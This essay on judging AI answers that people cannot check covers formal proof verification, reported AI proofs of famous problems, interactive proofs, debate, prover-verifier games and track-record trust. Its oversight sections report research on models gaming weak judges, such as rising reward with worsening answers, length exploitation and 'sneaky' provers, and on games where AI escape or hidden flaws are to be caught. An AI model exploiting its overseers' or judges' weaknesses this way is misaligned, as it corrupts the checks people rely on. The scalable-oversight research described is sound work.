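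No person will ever read those 200 terabytes, and they may not contain any insight. A checked solution is also not by itself evidence of general intelligence, because the program that produced this one does very little except solve problems of this type, much as Deep Blue only played chess.

Resemblance between solver and judge doesn't guarantee that the judge can check the solution, either. In 2012 the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki released four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of whole numbers with no common factor, and limits how often c can be much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Mochizuki had invented so much new terminology that few people could follow him. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German mathematicians, visited him in 2018 and concluded that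 one crucial step did not follow. He replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal published by his own institute printed the papers in 2021, but many number theorists remained unconvinced. Everyone involved had a human mind and the same professional training, but they could not agree because they lacked a check that both sides would accept.

### What a proof assistant settles

A program called a proof assistant can do this check. The user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language in which every term has an exact definition. The program breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small component called the kernel tests each step against a fixed list of logical rules. If a step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof. The test is the same whether a person, a language model or a random number generator proposed the step.

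This arrangement greatly reduces what people have to trust. An error in the tools that help write the proof may waste time, but it cannot get a false step past a sound kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean, the proof assistant most widely used for recent AI proofs, has had bugs like any other software. Programmers have written versions of its kernel in several programming languages because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

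Checking and finding are even further apart for formal proofs than for problems in NP. *The Mathematician at the Wall*, an online book chapter, notes that a program can always decide whether a given text is a valid formal proof. But in any sufficiently rich branch of mathematics, no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. A solver needs luck, insight or an enormous search to find a proof that a checker can verify just by working through it.

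Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Only someone who understands the question can catch and fix a mismatch. Suppose someone wants to prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, and writes that no whole numbers a and b satisfy (a/b)² = 2. If she has declared a and b as whole numbers, Lean will by default use whole-number division, which rounds down, so that 7/5 is 1. Her statement then means only that no whole number has a square of 2. Lean will accept a very short, correct proof of that, but it won't prove what she wanted.

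Reading a statement is usually far easier than reading its proof, but it still takes some work when the statement relies on long chains of definitions. One safeguard is for someone other than the prover to write the statement before there is a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was added to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Nobody had a proof at the time, so Loeffler and Stoll could not have adjusted the wording to suit one.

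### The claims of autumn 2026

These safeguards mattered a good deal in the months after OpenAI's announcement of 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) offered a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute promised $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's unreleased system had produced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to reach the solution, and that writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

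The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled. Two difficulties then arose that such a check does not cover.

Clay's official statement of the problem allows a solver to show that a flow can break down while an outside force, such as stirring, acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that OpenAI's proof uses such a force, which left open whether a flow can break down without one. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed in a 79-page paper that it can. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not yet published, so nobody else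 could fully check the paper.

The other difficulty was that OpenAI's readable paper and its Lean proof did not match, a finding by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge that Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, the computer checked one argument while people were trying to understand another. *Epistemic Value of Proof* describes how some philosophers have long criticized the idea that an ordinary proof is only an abbreviation of a formal one, partly because the two have to meet different requirements. A Lean proof can therefore establish a theorem without showing that every line of the accompanying paper is right.

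On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, and the next day it withdrew three. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also corrected proofs, statements and citations in 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A proof assistant would have rejected a false step caused by a wrong sign, but many of the manuscripts had no such check. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes an OpenAI representative as saying that the company had published about half of the results without full verification. The collection's notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that some results without a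 Lean proof "could have issues".

The manuscripts are a poor basis for estimating how often the model succeeds. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant enough. The manuscripts therefore exclude the failures and any correct answers OpenAI thought too minor.

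*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean certificate, but that much of it made no sense to an expert who read it. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient program can find even a slightly better approximation than current methods give. The reader was Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career. Her first impression was of something written by a person on psychedelics, and she found that it mentioned earlier work without explaining why it was relevant. Aaronson adds that people seem to have understood hardly any of the collection's proofs so far. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee would have rejected another of the manuscripts at once if a journal had sent it to him to review, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала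 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026).

A referee is usually right to reject an unintelligible paper by a human author, because confused writing is often a sign of a confused argument. This inference is much less reliable for a system that can write a valid proof but explain it badly. Similarly, we expect a pupil who can define a haiku to be able to recognise one, but that expectation may be wrong for a language model.

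The hardest test of the verification argument's second premise came on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a formula called the zeta function, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from its average pattern. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. According to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

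The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. Their joint announcement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), covers both the proof and the formal statement of the theorem. They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof, and worked from an exported copy in case the original files contained malicious code. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two other tools confirmed that the theorem was the one already stated in Mathlib.

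Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own check. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem in Lean by adding it as an axiom.

James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Hales's referees were about as confident after years of reading, but Maynard reached that confidence within days, when nobody yet understood the proof. People can therefore judge a solution they do not understand, so the second premise is false. However, checking the proof does not show how to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude, because a correct proof does not record who thought of what.

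On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Clay problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but mathematicians could not check the 1,147-page proof because the company kept it private while a committee of physicists considered it. OpenAI also claimed that day to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the number of steps needed to solve a SAT problem grows exponentially with the problem's size, even when each condition involves only three variables. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI published a Lean proof of this second claim, and that a group including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to propose the hypothesis in 1999, would verify and explain the proof. If the disproof holds, finding solutions is easier than most computer scientists had believed, though not necessarily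 as easy as checking them.

### What is lost without understanding

Few mathematicians had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so confirmation alone added little to what they already believed. Maynard said they had really wanted to know why it was true. Terence Tao, another leading mathematician, compared the proof to strip-mining, which extracts everything valuable and leaves the landscape barren. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, pairs his remark with *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), an essay by the American mathematician William Thurston. Thurston thought mathematicians succeed when they enable people to understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, and he denied that they are trying to fill a "production quota" of theorems and proofs.

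Thurston thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about whether it was true, and that people wanted a proof they could understand. He also knew from his own work that human mathematicians can prove theorems without helping others understand the subject. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. His papers did little to show other people how he thought, and within a few years most of them had left the field, although plenty of questions remained. In his later work he put much more effort into explaining his thinking.

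A small example shows what an explanation can add. The philosophical paper *mathematical understanding* discusses an observation by the ancient Greek mathematician Diophantus. The numbers 5 and 13 are each the sum of two squares, 2² + 1² and 3² + 2², and so is their product, 65, which is 7² + 4². The same holds for any two such numbers, because of this identity:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

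Anyone can check the identity (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)² by multiplying out both sides. That proves the theorem but doesn't show where the right-hand side came from. Another proof treats each pair of numbers as an arrow on a flat sheet, a steps across and b steps up, so that a² + b² is the square of its length. Arrows can be multiplied by multiplying their lengths and adding their angles, which produces an arrow that goes ac − bd across and ad + bc up. Someone who sees this no longer has to remember the identity, and can also use the idea for rotations, electrical circuits or clock arithmetic. Both proofs make the theorem equally certain, so the paper argues that mathematicians must have reasons besides establishing truth to look for new proofs of old theorems.

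Understanding also has practical uses that a certificate lacks. Someone who knows why a proof worked can often adapt it when the problem changes slightly, while someone who has only the certificate must ask the machine again. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) says that the principles behind its prizes concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already released a draft guide to the methods in the Riemann proof, so understanding may come some time after verification.

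Some critics go further and deny that such a proof is mathematics. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great achievement that has nothing to do with mountaineering. Mountaineering, like walking, is partly defined by its method, and if mathematics is the pursuit of human understanding, she has a point. But few people would define solving a problem by the method used. A machine that finds a correct proof has solved the problem it was set, just as the helicopter has reached the summit.

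A generally intelligent system should also be able to make some progress on explaining the proof. Alpöge has conceded that the code is "full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. A system that could find that route and teach it to number theorists would show an ability that the 17 million lines do not. Mathematicians could test the explanation without inspecting how the system arrived at it, by seeing whether readers can then prove things they could not prove before.

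## Judging answers that have no independent check

A proof assistant cannot check a thirty-year pension plan, and nobody can test the plan quickly. The same problem applies to much legal and strategic advice, many designs, and any theory that nobody can yet test. The verification argument fails for proofs because people can check them without understanding them, but it still has some force for answers like these.

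When people can't independently check a human expert's answer, they cross-examine the expert, ask for reasons they can follow, and find out how the expert's earlier advice turned out. Researchers have tried versions of all three methods on machines.

### Questioning someone who knows far more

A colour-blind woman can find out whether a friend sees colours that she can't. The friend gives her two balls that look identical to her and says that one is red and the other green. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, the friend will always know. If they are the same, the friend can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

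This is an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. An untrusted prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker with very little that a claim is true. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of a true claim, and any prover must have only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. The prover can't prepare for the questions because the checker chooses them at random.

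The same approach works for claims about enormous numbers of cases. A small example is the claim that exactly three of the four combinations of x and y make "x or y" true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula x + y − xy gives 1 for each of those three combinations and 0 for the fourth. A dishonest prover says these values add up to four.

1. The checker asks for a formula in x alone that adds up the results for y = 0 and y = 1. The true formula is x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to only 3. The prover therefore sends a false one, such as 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4.
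2. The checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x, say 5. The false formula gives 11, so the prover must now defend 11. The true value is 6.
3. The checker asks for a formula in y alone, with x fixed at 5. The true one is 5 − 4y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. The prover sends y + 5, whose values add up to 11.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 3, and puts both numbers into the original formula. The result is 5 + 3 − 15, or −7. The prover's formula gives 8, which exposes the lie.

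The checker did not need to know the true formulas in the first three steps. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each random number has at most a 1 in 101 chance of being a point where a false formula agrees with the true one. The prover's chance of getting a false claim accepted is therefore at most about 2%. Longer conditions produce curves that can cross more often, so the checker draws its random numbers from a larger range.

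Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations but adds only one round of questions, so 50 variables need about 50 rounds. A prover can also use this method to show that the total is zero, meaning that no combination works. Nobody knows a short certificate for that kind of "no" answer.

Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that interactive proofs can settle exactly the questions in a class called PSPACE, a result often written IP = PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, with no limit on time. One example is which player would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both played perfectly.

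In principle, a checker can be far weaker than the prover. But the prover has to compute totals over an enormous number of cases, and the claim has to be exact enough to turn into a formula, unlike the claim that a pension plan is wise.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the idea to a human checker who makes mistakes. In its example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If 10 of 100 requirements are violated, 29 random checks will find a violation about 95% of the time. If only one is violated, the organiser would need about 300 random checks for the same confidence, so checking all 100 would be quicker.

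Shamir's kind of proof avoids this problem because one wrong total forces the prover to send formulas that are wrong almost everywhere. Errors in ordinary arguments don't spread this way. A pension plan may contain one bad assumption about birth rates and still be sound in every other line.

More checks also give a good answer more chances to be wrongly rejected. An organiser who gets each check right 98% of the time, and rejects the schedule at the first apparent conflict, could reject a perfect schedule 44% of the time over 29 checks. Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks is still worthwhile. Their guarantees apply only to statements that are definitely true or false, and their simulations used language models as checkers instead of people.

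### Two debaters and a judge

A judge who doesn't know where to look for a mistake can have an opponent find it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, each trying to win. One of their examples is counting primes. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, but suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 173. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and since her two counts have to add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, and she has to divide it again. After ten divisions they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

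Debate can work in a similar way on a practical question. Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob says Bali is better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob points out that express passport service takes two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear every argument, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest one against the other's case.

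Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with limited computing power could settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters argued perfectly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation, and they designed versions of debate in which that debater needs far less. Neither result shows that debate works with human judges. Whether it does depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, a question Irving and colleagues left to experiments.

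The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate in words. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they could not read. The debaters could read it, and a program checked whether their quotations were genuine. In another version, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

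| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When language models acted as judges, more persuasive debaters made their verdicts more accurate, but more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. Lone advisers are risky for people too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their own answer, models persuaded them equally well of truths and falsehoods.

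The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment lacked information that a genuine quotation could supply, but a judge can also have all the facts and be unable to follow the reasoning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with a version in which only the proposer argued, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In these five pairings, which are too few to establish a general rule, the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising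 them.

Results with people are encouraging but modest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group heard from a single adviser and ended at about 49%, slightly below where it started. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken view of the topic. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing. A vote among several judges, weighted by their confidence, was right 65.3% of the time. Among the model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

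A wider gap in ability makes judging harder. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop or expose an opponent. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general Elo rating were 400 points higher, allowing for intermediate steps in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one.

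| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's large apparent lead is misleading, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A more useful finding is that stronger judges did better in debates, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. The estimates give only a rough idea of what would happen with much stronger systems, because the games are simple and the estimates come from extending straight lines fitted to the results.

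Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train a model, but this rewards the model for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing, according to earlier research cited by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without an opposing critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic largely prevented this decline and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers.

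The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

### Answers that people can follow

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training only for right answers can make solutions harder to check. Their model became very good at school mathematics, but its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

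The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples from the earlier provers, so the sneaky prover had to find subtler mistakes and the verifier had to get better at spotting them. Over several rounds, people who had played no part in the training judged the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and accurately.

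Training for clarity lowered accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the clearer model's accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. To try to avoid this loss, they had one model solve the problem in whatever way worked best and a second rewrite the solution for a checker without changing the answer. The pair got 56.9% right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. The models were small, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

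This division of work matters for the dispute about human-like methods because it separates finding an answer from justifying it. The solver can use a procedure that nobody would recognise, as long as the translator can produce an argument people can check. That argument doesn't have to describe what the solver did, just as a mathematician's proof doesn't have to describe how they first guessed the theorem.

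But a readable argument is useful only if its steps can be checked. Each line of a school mathematics solution is either right or wrong. A clear argument for a pension plan, however, may rest on a forecast of birth rates, and simpler writing doesn't make the forecast easier to judge. Both training methods also used problems with known answers, so developers who want clear and honest advice on open questions have to hope that what the model learned carries over.

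### Trusting a record

Most people don't know how the retina works but trust their eyesight because it has usually been right. Philosophers of science have asked whether a good track record can also justify trust in computers. In a 2009 definition that Schmidt and Blatt quote, Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to accept its results. A weather simulation that performs trillions of calculations is opaque to everyone, including its programmers.

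Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019) argues that such a simulation can still provide knowledge if it is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism, and it adapts an older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. To judge reliability, they consider past successes, whether programmers have tested the software against its specification and the world, whether its results hold under small changes in the assumptions, and whether experts built and used it competently. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the view from simulations to algorithms in general, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies it to medical AI.

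A diagnostic program's track record is persuasive evidence of its reliability because a hospital can compare thousands of its diagnoses with what surgeons or later tests found. If the program was right in all 300 cases checked, the hospital can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, as long as new patients resemble the earlier ones.

That condition is hard to meet for the answers people most need help judging. A system may have been right about thousands of quarterly budgets, but a thirty-year plan is a different kind of problem, and waiting for 300 results would take far too long. Testing the system on the past helps only a little. Testers could give it the facts available in 1990 and ask for a pension plan, but they would know only what happened under the policy the government adopted, not what would have happened under the system's plan. A language model may also have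 been trained on text about the decades that followed.

A track record usually consists of the cases that were easiest to check, so they may also be the easiest to get right. KataGo's excellent record against ordinary opponents did not predict how badly it would play against an opponent trained to beat it.

Knowing how a system works can make it safer to trust its answers to new questions based on its past accuracy. For example, a mathematician can confirm that adding hours by rotating angles works even for sums that nobody has tried.

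### Tests follow what people can mark

All the debate experiments described above used questions with known answers, because researchers needed to know the right answer to tell whether the judge had chosen it. Trusting debate to judge open questions therefore means extrapolating from those results. The same extrapolation makes it hard to judge a machine's answers to open questions by its record on questions with known answers.

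Testers, too, can score competence only where somebody can tell right answers from wrong ones, so they tend to choose mathematics, programming and puzzles. Developers have the same reason to train on these tasks. Elasky and colleagues observe that AI systems have made less progress in areas such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where programs can't easily check the results. They chose code and logic for their study so they could measure mistakes exactly.

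This drift can make a system look more general than anyone knows it to be. Suppose 40% of the work in a profession is easy to mark, and a machine gets 95% of that part right. Its success rate across the whole job could be anything from 38% to 98%, depending on how it does on the rest. A better score on the easily marked part would shift that range slightly but not narrow it.

Even tasks that seem easy to mark have proved difficult to mark correctly. When Epoch AI revised its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems, although mathematicians had written them to have definite answers. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks marked by automated tests. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests, which rejected correct solutions. OpenAI makes some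 of the models evaluated on this benchmark, so it has an interest in blaming the benchmark for their failures. The percentage also doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because the auditors selected ones that models often failed. But even if the other 362 tasks were faultless, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty.

Errors in an answer key bias a test as well as adding noise. If the key to a 100-question test has ten wrong answers, a system that gets everything right scores 90, while one that makes the same ten mistakes as the examiners scores 100. The test then rewards resemblance to the people who wrote it, though it was meant to measure only results. As a system improves, a larger share of its apparent failures are the examiners' mistakes, and people must do more work to identify them.

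### When nobody can tell

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in peas in 1866, but few scientists saw their importance until 1900. His reasoning was just as good before they did. If nobody can tell whether a machine's pension plan is brilliant or foolish, that is likewise due to the limits of the judges and their methods. If someone later invented a better method and found that the plan was excellent, it would be odd to conclude that the machine had only then become intelligent.

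Defining intelligence by results doesn't guarantee that anyone can measure it. Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score, but no program can calculate that score. Similarly, a machine can succeed or fail at a task that nobody knows how to mark, and its failures can go unnoticed.

It is a mistake to treat an answer as good just because nobody can find a fault in it. A clever plan and a subtly disastrous one may look equally convincing to a judge who can't follow either. If a government can't evaluate a machine's plan, it can sensibly refuse to risk pension funds on it without claiming that the machine is unintelligent.
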